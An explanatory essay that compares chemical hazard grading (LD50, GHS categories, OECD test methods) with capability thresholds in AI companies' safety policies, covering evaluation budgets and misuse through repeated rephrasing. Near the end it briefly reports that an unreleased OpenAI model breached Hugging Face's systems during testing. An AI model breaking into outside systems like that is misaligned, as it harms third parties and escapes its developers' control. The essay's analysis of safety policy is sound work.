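# Grading dangerous AI capabilities by analogy with chemical hazard classification

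## Hazard, exposure, severity and risk in chemicals and in AI

Chemical hazard classification sorts substances into grades of danger according to test results. Each grade carries a label and duties for the firms that make, ship or sell the substance. Since September 2023, AI companies have published similar safety policies. The company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. If a result is above a level set in advance, the policy requires the company to add protections. California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI now ask large developers to define such levels.

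In both fields, a single grade summarizes a good deal of evidence. To interpret a grade correctly, readers must distinguish what a chemical or AI system could do, who comes into contact with it, and how bad the result would be. Toxicologists call these hazard, exposure and severity, and the terms also apply to AI, though imperfectly.

### The vocabulary, with a bottle of bleach

Household bleach is mostly water, with about 5% sodium hypochlorite. The same liquid could be in a bottle in a locked store or in an open cup on a kitchen table.

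Hazard is the harm a substance could do if people came into contact with it. The UK government's guidance page *Sodium hypochlorite* (2025) describes bleach of 6% strength or less as a mild to moderate irritant. Above 6%, swallowing any amount may corrode tissue. Bleach of a given strength is equally hazardous in the store and in a cup, because hazard depends on the liquid's own properties.

Exposure covers who meets the hazard, how much of it and how often. Bleach in a locked store creates almost no exposure, but a two-year-old may drink it from a cup. For this reason, *Chemical safety in the home*, a page on the Northern Ireland government site nidirect, advises keeping bleach in a locked cupboard where children can neither reach nor see it.

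Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. Accidentally swallowing a small mouthful of household bleach usually causes a burning sensation and thirst, while concentrated bleach can do life-threatening damage. People often confuse severity with potency, which is how little of a substance it takes to produce a given effect. The vapour from a cut onion is potent because a trace of it makes the eyes water, but the harm passes in minutes. Table salt can kill, which is the most severe harm possible, but its potency is low because it takes a large quantity to do so. Diluting bleach reduces the amount of sodium hypochlorite in each mouthful but doesn't change the potency of sodium hypochlorite.

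Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given both hazard and exposure. The Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations' rules for classifying and labelling chemicals, gives the relation as hazard × exposure = risk (United Nations, 2024). The formula correctly implies that risk is close to zero when either factor is, but the multiplication is not literal because the two factors have no common units.

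In *Health Risk Assessment of Household Bleach*, written for New Zealand's Ministry of Health, Ashworth (2015) first identified the hazards, then gathered data on the doses that cause injury, estimated how much a child might take in, and finally characterised the risk. For swallowing, he assumed that a child drank 50 millilitres of bleach at 5% or 10% strength, and divided the resulting dose by a reference dose that toxicologists regard as safe. The ratio was above 1, so injury was possible. For a splash on the skin, the ratio was below 1. The method is rough, because most of the dose data came from animals given far more than a household accident would deliver, and case reports of skin injury do not fit well with the low ratio for splashes.

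The New Zealand records that Ashworth used show an average of 26 hospital admissions a year from bleach between 2006 and 2011, and no deaths from accidental exposure. Nobody could have worked out those numbers from the chemistry of bleach alone, because they also depend on where people store it, how the bottles close and whether toddlers can get to them.

### From test data to a label and a set of duties

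A hazard category turns test data into a warning label and required actions. In the GHS, a hazard class is a kind of danger, such as acute toxicity (poisoning by a single or brief exposure), and a category is a grade within it. Under *Health Hazard Criteria (Mandatory)*, the rule OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, uses to apply the system, the classifier collects the relevant data, reviews them to identify the chemical's hazards, and decides whether it counts as hazardous and to what degree. The category then determines the pictogram, signal word and standard warning sentence on the container. In workplaces, the United Nations also expects safety data sheets and staff training. An employer or a shopkeeper can act on the category without seeing the underlying study.

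Acute toxicity categories grade chemicals by potency. The effect is death in every category, and a substance's category depends on the dose needed to cause it. UNITAR's *Hazard Classification and the Globally Harmonized System*, a leaflet from the United Nations' training institute, describes chemicals as classified by type of hazard and "severity of the effect", which is imprecise for acute toxicity.

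Chemical hazard classification leaves out exposure almost entirely. OSHA restricts the term "hazard classification" to a chemical's intrinsic properties, and the United Nations leaves the assessment and management of risk to national authorities. For example, workers in a drug factory may handle a substance that carries a hazard label, while a patient who swallows the same substance gets a leaflet about side effects. A doctor has set the patient's dose, and a drug regulator has already accepted the risk that comes with it.

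### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The closest equivalent to a hazard category in AI is the capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a company or a law requires more safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. A company usually starts from a threat model, a plausible way its AI could lead to a catastrophe, and sets the threshold at the ability the AI would need for that to happen. If testers find that a new model has this ability, the company must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and restrict what users can get out of it. Most of the policies also commit the company not to release a model if those protections are inadequate.

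OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In biology and chemistry, High means that the model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the company's first Critical rating, for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The wording of these levels may change, because OpenAI was already rewriting the framework two weeks before that announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

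A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries have had such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For UK nuclear plants, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

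Bleach regulation illustrates the practical difference between a capability threshold and a risk threshold. New Zealand regulates holdings of more than 100 litres of bleach at concentrations above 25%. An inspector can check both figures on the spot, and in that respect the rule resembles a capability threshold. A risk threshold would instead cap the number of people bleach may injure in a year, and somebody would have to estimate that number before the product went on sale.

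Risk is harder to estimate for AI because, according to Koessler and colleagues, there are few past incidents to learn from, the harms are rare but enormous, and how the systems work and why they fail is poorly understood. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. Risk thresholds also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates, since they may proceed only if the estimate is low, and the uncertainty gives them room to do so. A model's capabilities are easier to test, so companies use capability as a stand-in for risk.

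The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, also supports capability thresholds. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls them an effective compromise and contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can draw on empirical data and well-understood failures. The Forum's support is weak evidence because its members already use these thresholds. Koessler and colleagues, at a research centre on AI governance, provide stronger evidence because they reach the same conclusion while arguing that risk thresholds are better in principle.

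Using capability as a stand-in for risk leaves out other factors. Koessler and colleagues name the number, skill and willingness of the people who might misuse a model, and how well society has prepared. A company that ignores these factors can be too strict and restrict a model that no attacker could have reached. It can also set its cyber threshold at a far higher level of risk than its biology threshold without anyone noticing, because nothing puts the two on a common scale. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) add that a capability threshold still contains an implicit decision about how much risk to tolerate. They also object that thresholds for spectacular misuse miss slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination.

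Koessler and colleagues propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide what level of risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk past that level, and from then on rely mainly on the capability thresholds. This would at least make the decision about acceptable risk explicit. Setting the capability thresholds would still involve an unreliable estimate of risk, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

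### How far the comparison carries

Capability corresponds roughly to hazard, and safeguards correspond to measures that reduce exposure. Locking bleach in a cupboard lowers the risk but does not change the bleach's hazard category. Similarly, an AI company's safeguards lower the risk without changing the model's rating. The table lists the correspondences.

| Chemicals | AI counterpart | Strength of the match |
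|---|---|---|
| Substance | A model, with the tools and prompts that go with it | Weak: the substance's properties stay fixed, while the model's measured ability depends on the set-up |
| Dose | The computing budget in a test, or the amount of help a user gets | Weak: a dose enters the victim's body, while the user is the one who spends the budget |
| Effect | A dangerous task completed, or uplift (how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have) | Weak: the test shows a step towards harm, and an animal test shows the harm itself |
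| Exposed population | Users, and the people whom users or the model might harm | Weak: with bleach, the person who touches it is usually the one it injures |
| Label | A published rating such as High or Critical | Fair: a label warns the person holding the bottle, while a rating mostly binds the company that issued it |
| Controls | Refusals, access limits, monitoring, security for the weights | Fair: both reduce contact with the hazard, but AI controls must withstand people who want to defeat them |

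The mismatch in the first row matters most. OSHA asks for standardised test conditions so that laboratories can reproduce the result for a given substance. An AI tester can also standardise conditions and get a repeatable score, but that score applies only to those conditions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), a team led from the UK AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of hard tasks. They allowed the models roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The larger budgets raised scores substantially on several of the task sets, including cybersecurity and advanced mathematics. Newer models scored higher at large budgets, where they solved tasks that had been out of reach, so a test with a fixed small budget can understate each generation's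 capabilities by more than the last. The gains varied between task sets, but the team used deliberately simple methods, and a determined user could probably get larger gains.

A chemical's hazard can depend on what it is mixed with, just as a model's can depend on the tools connected to it. Bleach mixed with an acidic cleaner gives off chlorine gas, which can kill at high concentrations. A chemist can list such reactions in advance and have a warning printed on the bottle, but nobody can list the tools that people will connect to a model next year.

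AI companies try to deal with this through elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), matches the effort testers put into elicitation to the resources of the attackers the company is concerned about. The evaluation scored this provision at 75% and asked for more detail on those resources. The approach is sensible, but it brings exposure into what looked like a measurement of hazard, because testers must decide who the attacker is before deciding how much effort to use. The reference to "novices" in OpenAI's definition of High has a similar effect. So does the comparison with the tools of 2021, since toxicologists don't grade a poison by how much worse it is than existing poisons.

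People also misuse models on purpose. Deliberate harm occurs with chemicals too, and Ashworth notes that the most serious injuries from bleach usually follow large intentional doses. He mostly assessed accidents, though, and their frequency is easier to predict because a toddler doesn't study how to get past a lock. Someone who wants a weapon can look for the model with the weakest safeguards and keep rephrasing a request until it works, so last year's frequency of misuse is a poor guide to next year's.

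Exposure to an AI model can also begin before its release. Axios reported in August 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The people exposed to a chemical before sale are factory workers and drivers, while those exposed to a model under test can include outsiders who have never heard of it.

Given these mismatches, copying chemical categories directly into AI policy would be a mistake. The comparison is more useful as a source of questions, three of which apply to any grade in either field. Does the grade measure potency, severity, ability under one set of test conditions, or some mixture of these? What does it leave out that affects the harm people suffer? How do the graded parties respond? For example, a firm whose duties begin at a certain strength of bleach may develop a milder product or sell nearly the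 same one just below the threshold.

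## The LD50: one number from a dose-response curve

The GHS grades acute toxicity by the median lethal dose, or LD50, the dose that kills half of a large group of test animals. Trevan proposed the measure and its abbreviation in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (1927). He wanted a reliable way to check the strength of medicines, not a way to grade dangerous chemicals.

Some important drugs of the 1920s, including insulin and the foxglove-based heart medicine digitalis, did not come in pure form. Their strength varied from batch to batch and nobody could measure it by weighing, so laboratories injected each batch into mice, frogs or guinea pigs and judged its strength by the effect. Pillai, Kobayashi and colleagues point out in *John William Trevan's concept of Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)* that these drugs have a small margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one, so an error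 could harm a patient.

### The trouble with a "minimal lethal dose"

Laboratories at the time usually reported a "minimal lethal dose". Anyone who had done the experiments knew that a dose slightly smaller than one that kills all or most animals of a species still kills some, although the phrase, taken literally, implies that it kills none. Some researchers used the phrase for the dose that kills an occasional animal, others for the dose that kills half, and others for the dose that kills all. For cocaine in mice, the dose that kills every animal is 3.85 times the highest dose that nearly all of them survive. For dysentery toxin in mice, the ratio is about 20, so two careful laboratories could publish figures for the same toxin that differed by a factor of about 20.

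Trevan started from the fact that animals of one species differ in how much poison they can survive. Each mouse has an individual lethal dose, the smallest amount that would kill it. Measuring this dose directly is impractical because an experimenter would have to give one mouse larger and larger doses, wait for each to clear, and hope that its sensitivity didn't change between doses.

Testing groups of animals gets around the problem. If 55% of the mice in a large group die at 0.5 mg, then about 55% of mice have an individual lethal dose of 0.5 mg or less. Testing more groups at other doses gives more points, and a smooth line through them forms an S-shaped curve. Trevan called this curve the "characteristic" of a particular drug, effect and species, and toxicologists now call it a dose-response curve. The term "minimal lethal dose" would have a clear meaning only if all mice were identical,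 in which case the curve would be a vertical line.

### Cocaine in mice, worked through

Trevan used cocaine as his main example because it comes as stable crystals, so he knew exactly how much he was injecting. He adjusted each dose to the animal's weight and gave it into a vein. Pillai and colleagues reprint his results as rounded percentages:

| Dose (mg per 20 g mouse) | Share killed |
|---|---|
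| 0.3 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 100% |

The groups were large for the period. At 0.4 mg, for example, 11 of 69 mice died, and at 0.7 mg, 37 of 44.

The median comes from the smoothed curve, on which 16% of mice die at 0.4 mg and 54% at 0.5 mg. Linear interpolation puts the 50% point 34/38 of the way between those doses, at 0.49 mg. For a 20-gram mouse, that is about 24.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, the unit toxicologists now use for an LD50.

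Trevan chose the median over two other averages of the individual lethal doses, the mean (0.515 mg) and the most common value (about 0.44 mg). He considered the mean the best choice in theory, but the median was close to it for most poisons and much easier to find. An experimenter can try a few doses, see where deaths pass 50%, and test the remaining animals near that dose without mapping the whole curve.

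The median is also easier to estimate precisely than doses near the ends of the curve. If every animal in a group dies, the dose may have been just high enough to kill them all or far higher, and if every animal survives, it may have been just low enough to spare them or far lower. Near the middle of the curve, a small change in dose noticeably changes the number of deaths, so the death count provides more information about the dose.

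### How far chance can move the result

Even the median is hard to estimate precisely with few animals. Suppose an experimenter injects 30 mice with exactly the median dose. Each mouse has an even chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 15, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.74. Trevan treated three standard deviations as the practical limit, since chance alone produces a result outside it only about once in 370 tests. Three standard deviations are 8.2 deaths, or 27.4% of the group, so anything from 7 to 23 deaths is consistent with the median dose.

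The error in the dose is smaller than the error in the deaths, because the cocaine curve is steep. If an unknown dose kills 15 of 30 mice, it was probably between 0.43 and 0.58 mg.

Small groups give much less reliable results. If five mice receive the median lethal dose, any number of them could die, from none to all five. Trevan also calculated that when a dose that kills 25% of mice is compared with one that kills 75%, using five mice for each, the stronger dose kills more mice in only 92% of tests, and the weaker dose appears stronger in about 2%. He concluded that about 30 animals gave the best return for the cost, and that experimenters must keep inconsistent results unless they have clear evidence of a mistake in technique.

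He could check the theory against extensive insulin data, in which the effect was convulsions instead of death. For twelve batches, the theory predicted a standard deviation across repeated tests of 12.45% of the average, and the actual figure was 12.65%.

But larger groups can't remove every error. Cocaine gave stable results for more than a year, but Trevan's whole stock of mice once became less sensitive to insulin, and the median rose by 54%. Guinea pigs gave different medians for diphtheria toxin in summer and in winter. Trevan's remedy was to test each new batch alongside a preserved standard sample, which he injected into a second group of animals at the same time. A change in the animals' sensitivity would shift both medians, and their ratio would still show how strong the new batch was. So the LD50 was originally used mainly to compare two samples of the same drug on the same day.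 A laboratory that measures the LD50 of a new industrial chemical usually has no such standard for comparison.

### The probit model: a median and a slope

The cocaine data are lopsided. A few hardy mice survive doses well above the median, and this stretches the curve to the right. The same happens with most chemicals, and statisticians deal with it by working with the logarithm of the dose, which puts equal ratios at equal distances: the step from 5 to 50 mg is as long as the step from 50 to 500. According to the OECD's *Guidance Document on Acute Oral Toxicity Testing* (2001), individual lethal doses on this scale generally follow the familiar bell-shaped normal distribution. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, publishes the test methods that its member countries accept from one another.)

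Two numbers describe a normal distribution completely, its centre and its width. The centre is the logarithm of the LD50. The width shows how much the animals differ, and toxicologists usually express it as a slope, the number of standard deviations that fit into a tenfold increase in dose. A steep slope means that the animals are much alike. The share killed at any dose is then

share killed = Φ(slope × log₁₀(dose ÷ LD50)),

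where Φ is the standard table that converts a number of standard deviations into a percentage. This is the probit model, short for "probability unit".

The model fits Trevan's cocaine data well. Pillai and colleagues used it to calculate an LD50 of 0.51 mg from those data, compared with Trevan's 0.49 mg. A line through his four middle groups has a slope of roughly 8.

They also used invented data to show how much the estimate depends on having doses on both sides of the median. Seven doses that killed from 5% to 95% of the animals gave an LD50 of 116, with a standard error of 18. The four lowest doses alone, which killed at most 30%, gave an LD50 of 229, with a standard error of 210.

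### Two substances with the same LD50

The curve is described by two numbers, the LD50 and the slope, so a table that lists only the LD50 omits the slope. For example, two substances could both have an LD50 of 100 mg/kg, but one could have a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 8.

A dose of 50 mg/kg is half the median lethal dose, and log₁₀(0.5) is −0.30. Multiplying by a slope of 2 puts this dose 0.6 standard deviations below the centre, where 27% of animals die according to the table. With a slope of 8, it is 2.4 standard deviations below, and 0.8% die. Two substances with the same LD50 can therefore kill very different shares of animals at the same lower dose.

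| Dose (mg/kg) | Killed, slope 2 | Killed, slope 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% | practically none |
| 25 | 11% | fewer than one in a million |
| 50 | 27% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 73% | 99.2% |

Above the median, the order reverses and the steep substance kills more. Which substance is more dangerous depends on the doses people encounter. Accidental exposures are mostly small, and at small doses the shallow substance is far worse. It kills one animal in a hundred at about 7 mg/kg, while the steep one takes 51 mg/kg to do the same. No midpoint shows how steep the curve is, and this includes the "time horizon" of an AI model, the length of task that it completes half the time.

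Both slopes are plausible. With a slope of 8, the dose that kills 99% of animals is 3.8 times the dose that kills 1%, close to Trevan's ratio of 3.85 for cocaine in mice. One of the OECD's current test methods assumes a slope of 2 by default. Trevan's ratio for dysentery toxin was about 20, which suggests a slope between 2 and 8, though its curve is too lopsided for the model to fit well.

A median can also hide a vulnerable group. Trevan illustrated this with a population split equally between two varieties of animal, one more sensitive than the other. A dose that kills 96% of the sensitive variety and 4% of the hardy one kills 50% overall, so it is the LD50 of the mixed population. He suggested that mice given dysentery toxin might also have been a mixed population, because some may have carried antitoxin in their blood.

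Pillai and colleagues take this objection furthest. They argue that grouping chemicals by LD50 alone "may have little relevance" and that classifiers should use the characteristic as well. The first claim seems too strong, since an LD50 of 5 mg/kg and one of 2,000 mg/kg indicate very different levels of toxicity whatever the slopes are. The second is reasonable but would require many animals, because estimating a slope means testing several doses. Trevan put the requirement at 113 animals for digitalis and 624 for insulin.

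### What critics objected to

After Trevan, toxicologists used the LD50 for much more than standardising drugs. By the 1980s nearly every government guideline on testing chemicals called for it. In the 1960s, researchers determined LD50s for distilled water and for reduced iron, a powdered form of the metal. They gave male rats eleven different doses of the iron, up to 200 grams per kilogram of body weight, as a thick suspension pumped into the stomach. For a 200-gram rat, the volume would have been 15 to 20 ml, while Pillai and colleagues put the capacity of a rat's stomach at about 3.4 ml. The resulting LD50 for iron, 98.6 g/kg, may therefore largely reflect the effects of overfilling the stomach rather than the toxicity of the metal.

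The toxicologists Zbinden and Flury-Roversi made the best-known scientific case against the test in 1981. They observed that the LD50 changes with the animal's species, strain, age, sex and diet, how long it has fasted, and the temperature, caging and season. Standard conditions reduce this variation but never remove it. *Rodent LD50 Tests* draws on their review and adds causes from later work, such as the source of the chemical and the time of day. The LD50 is therefore not a fixed property of a chemical, as its boiling point is, and repeat studies of one chemical sometimes put it in different hazard categories.

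Much of the precision in published LD50 figures is therefore false. Using more animals narrows the statistical error within one laboratory but doesn't reduce the differences between laboratories. A result of 490 mg/kg with a narrow margin of error may be accurate only for one colony of rats in one month. Zbinden and Flury-Roversi thought that approximate methods using far fewer animals were precise enough for most purposes, and wanted to allow the classical test only in the rare cases that required high precision.

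Zbinden and Flury-Roversi also objected that even a precise LD50 leaves out most of what a doctor needs to know. Two poisons can have the same LD50 even if one stops the breathing within minutes and the other destroys the liver over a week. The LD50 does not include the cause or time of death, and an animal that survives with permanent damage counts the same as one that never fell ill. They judged it of limited use for predicting either the lethal dose in humans or the symptoms of an overdose. (Data from human poisonings provide a separate check on that judgement.) They proposed a short study in a few animals, measuring body functions, blood chemistry and tissue damage, which they considered more useful to emergency physicians and poison centres.

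Animal-welfare groups questioned the motive for testing as well as the method. *Rodent LD50 Tests* quotes the Humane Society of the United States, which charged in 1983 that companies ran the test to protect themselves in court if a new product injured someone.

### Why regulators kept a rough figure

The LD50 remained in use despite these criticisms because the differences between substances are much larger than the errors in the test. The oral LD50 in rats is about 0.65 mg/kg for the pesticide aldicarb, 6 mg/kg for sodium cyanide, 190 mg/kg for caffeine and 3,000 mg/kg for table salt. An error of 30%, or even a factor of two, doesn't change that order, and a shopkeeper deciding what to lock up needs the order more than the exact values.

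Regulators also use the LD50 in ways that reduce animal testing. According to the OECD guidance, many of them estimate a mixture's toxicity from a weighted average of its ingredients' LD50s, which avoids testing each mixture. Most authorities need only a range for classification, rather than an exact value.

This defence is convincing for substances whose LD50s are far apart, and Zbinden and Flury-Roversi largely agreed with it, since they accepted approximate values themselves. It is weak near the boundary between two categories, where a modest error changes the label. It also does not justify killing dozens of animals for a figure that regulators will use only to choose between a few grades.

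### How the OECD replaced the classical test

The classical LD50 test for swallowed chemicals was the OECD's Guideline 401. The 1981 version required 30 animals, and a 1987 revision reduced that to 20. The OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001) concedes that the designers of the original never properly considered how to avoid unnecessary suffering. Public pressure continued after the revision, and member countries agreed to delete the guideline once they had three satisfactory replacements.

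The deletion of Guideline 401 took effect on 17 December 2002. OECD countries have agreed to accept one another's test data, but the agreement did not cover Guideline 401 tests begun after that date. A company that used the old method might therefore have to pay for another study using a newer one.

In all three replacement tests, researchers give animals, usually female rats, a single dose by stomach tube and follow them for up to 14 days. The numbers below come from the OECD guidance. The death figures count only deaths caused by the substance itself, for substances with an LD50 below 5,000 mg/kg.

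| Method | Procedure | Animals | Deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline 420, fixed dose procedure | Groups of five at preset doses; testers look for clear signs of poisoning | 5 to 7 | About 1 | A range for the LD50 |
| Guideline 423, acute toxic class method | Groups of three at preset doses; testers count deaths | About 7 | 2 to 3 | A range for the LD50 |
| Guideline 425, up-and-down procedure | One animal at a time; the dose goes down after a death and up after a survival, usually by a factor of 3.2 | 6 to 9 | 2 to 3 | An estimated LD50 with a margin of error |

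The OECD thus still uses the LD50, though it abolished one test for measuring it. Guideline 425 estimates the LD50 directly, and the other two methods place it within a range whose limits match the GHS categories.

OECD Guideline 420, *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001), departs furthest from Trevan's method because it doesn't require any animal to die. It sets fixed doses of 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 mg/kg. Testers first try single animals to find a suitable starting dose, beginning at 300 mg/kg if they know nothing about the substance. They then bring the group at the chosen dose up to five animals and look for "evident toxicity", meaning signs clear enough that the next fixed dose would probably kill most animals or leave them in severe and lasting distress.

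If at least one animal in the group shows evident toxicity and no more than one dies, the test ends and the substance gets its category. If two or more die, testers move down to the next dose, and if none die or show evident toxicity, they move up. Testers infer the lethal dose from signs of toxicity without observing it. For example, evident toxicity without deaths at 300 mg/kg implies that 2,000 mg/kg would kill most animals, so the LD50 probably lies between the two.

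The procedure also provides some of the information that critics found lacking in the LD50. Testers record tremors, convulsions, breathing, behaviour and when each sign appears and disappears, and they open every animal afterwards to look for damaged organs. The method spares animals a good deal of suffering, but the laboratory still kills the survivors at the end of the observation period.

Unlike a death, "evident toxicity" requires judgement to identify, and this apparent subjectivity may have discouraged laboratories from using the method. *Guidance to support the use of evident toxicity* (Sewell, Andrew and colleagues, 2022), by a group from industry, a British centre for reducing animal research and other bodies, aims to help testers recognise it more consistently.

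The OECD guidance expects all three replacements to perform poorly when the dose-response curve is shallow. For example, the two invented substances both have an LD50 of 100 mg/kg, so both belong in the range from 50 to 300 mg/kg. If a laboratory gives 50 mg/kg to five animals, the chance that two or more die is about 42% for the substance with a slope of 2 and less than 0.1% for the one with a slope of 8. If two or more die, the laboratory tests 5 mg/kg next, and the substance with the shallower curve is then likely to receive a stricter grade than its LD50 warrants.

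Statistical modelling of Guideline 420 also shows that the method becomes more likely to assign too strict a grade as the slope falls below 2, while the risk of too mild a grade is negligible. Erring towards strictness is arguably better here, because a substance with a shallow dose-response curve is more dangerous at low doses than one with a steeper curve and the same LD50. But the stricter grade results from chance, so another laboratory testing the same substance may see only one death and assign the milder grade.

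Testing only one sex makes the animals more alike and the result more repeatable, but it has a similar drawback. Where the sexes differ, females are usually slightly more sensitive. For some chemicals, though, males are more sensitive, and a test on females will understate the hazard unless somebody suspects this beforehand and tests males instead.

### Animal-free methods in 2025 and 2026

Regulators still require animal tests of swallowed chemicals for labelling and risk assessment, according to *New supporting data to guide the use of evident toxicity*, a summary of research behind the British guidance. In the United States, the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *TSCA acute oral toxicity* lists the OECD methods among those that companies may use for industrial chemicals.

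To replace an animal test, toxicologists need to split the harm into steps they can test in the laboratory. *Assessment of immunotoxicity in the 21st century* describes the steps for allergic skin reactions: the chemical binds to skin proteins, skin cells become inflamed, and two kinds of immune cell respond in turn. Toxicologists built laboratory tests for the first three steps, and the OECD now has a guideline for combining such results without animals. Death from a swallowed poison is harder to split up, because it can begin in the heart, lungs, liver or brain, and the body may first convert the chemical into something more or less toxic.

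Under the OECD's Guidance Document 129, a laboratory measures how much of a chemical kills cells in a dish and uses the result to choose a starting dose for the animal test. A good starting dose means fewer animals are needed, but the hazard category is still based on the results in rats. *Development of a tool for measuring uncertainty of acute cytotoxicity results* is an attempt to make the cell measurements more dependable. Other researchers use computers to predict toxicity from chemical structure, as in *SbD4Skin by EosCloud*, which covers poisoning through the skin.

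Policy on replacing animal tests is moving faster than the methods needed to replace them. Regulatory tests in the European Union used over 15 million animals between 2015 and 2023, almost 40% of them for chemical safety, and the European Commission (2026) calls progress in replacing them "too slow". The Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026), published on 1 June, contains 22 actions across 15 areas of regulation, including industrial chemicals and pesticides. In Healthcare Digital's *Are European Regulations Closer to Ending Animal Testing?*, Julia Baines of the campaign group PETA UK said the roadmap already marks acute toxicity tests for replacement. A conference in 2029 will review progress, according to Politis' *EU Sets Out Roadmap to End Animal Testing in Chemical Safety Assessments*.

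In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration changed its regulations to make clear that companies may use non-animal methods, where appropriate, to test the safety of drugs before trials in people (FDA, 2026). The change does not apply to industrial chemicals.

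## The GHS: how test results become hazard classes

An oral toxicity test in rats gives an LD50, or a range for it. The GHS divides the continuous LD50 scale into five categories of acute toxicity. The cut-offs and label wording below come from the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023).

| Category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Symbol | Signal word | Warning |
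|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or less | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Above 2,000, up to 5,000 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

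A substance with an LD50 of 300 mg/kg falls in Category 3, and one with an LD50 of 301 mg/kg falls in Category 4. By the rat figures given earlier, aldicarb is in Category 1, sodium cyanide in Category 2, caffeine in Category 3 and table salt in Category 5.

There are fewer distinct labels than categories. Categories 1 and 2 share a label, although aldicarb, in Category 1, is about nine times as potent as sodium cyanide, in Category 2. The biggest change comes above 300 mg/kg, where an exclamation mark replaces the skull and crossbones and "Warning" replaces "Danger". The words "fatal", "toxic" and "harmful" grade potency, as the categories do, though they sound like grades of severity. A "harmful" substance can also kill, but only at a higher dose.

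### Where the cut-offs came from

Before the GHS, a chemical could count as flammable or cancer-causing in one country but not in another, and exporters needed specialists to prepare different labels for each market. Governments at the United Nations' 1992 environment conference called for a single system. An OECD advisory group compared the existing schemes, negotiated a compromise for each type of health and environmental hazard, and sent the result to the United Nations in 2001.

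The OECD's *Classification criteria for health hazards and hazards to the environment (including mixtures)* (2001) gives a specific source for only one of the oral cut-offs, 5 mg/kg, which transport regulators already used to sort dangerous goods into packing groups by degree of danger. It explains the others only in general terms: the group combined elements of the existing schemes of OECD countries and transport regulators, and included enough categories to meet everyone's needs. The 300 mg/kg cut-off is a line that the negotiating authorities could accept, rather than a natural boundary in toxicology.

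Category 5 is for substances that are fairly harmless to most people but may endanger vulnerable groups. The United Nations discourages animal tests in this range unless the results are very likely to help protect human health.

Negotiators can change the cut-offs. Between 2001 and 2023, the upper limit of Category 4 for inhaled gases rose from 5,000 to 20,000 parts per million, while the oral cut-offs stayed the same. The eleventh edition of the GHS appeared in September 2025, according to *The eleventh revision of GHS has been published*, a notice from the software vendor Trace One.

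Countries choose which categories to adopt, but they are not supposed to change the cut-offs, and a country that adopts one category should also adopt every stricter one. OSHA uses four oral categories, ending at 2,000 mg/kg. REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic* lists the same four for the European Union. Table salt is less toxic than the 2,000 mg/kg cut-off, so it needs no acute-toxicity warning under either set of rules.

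### Calculating the category of a mixture

If a supplier has test results for the whole mixture, those results decide the category. If not, the supplier compares the product with similar mixtures that somebody has tested. If that is impossible too, the supplier calculates an acute toxicity estimate (ATE) for the mixture from its ingredients:

100 ÷ ATEmix = C₁ ÷ ATE₁ + C₂ ÷ ATE₂ + …

C is an ingredient's percentage of the mixture, and the ingredient's ATE is its LD50 if somebody has measured one. A low LD50 makes a term large, so a little strong poison can outweigh a lot of weak poison. Harmless ingredients such as water and sugar add nothing. Suppliers normally ignore ingredients below 1%, unless they have reason to think one matters even at that level, as a Category 1 poison might.

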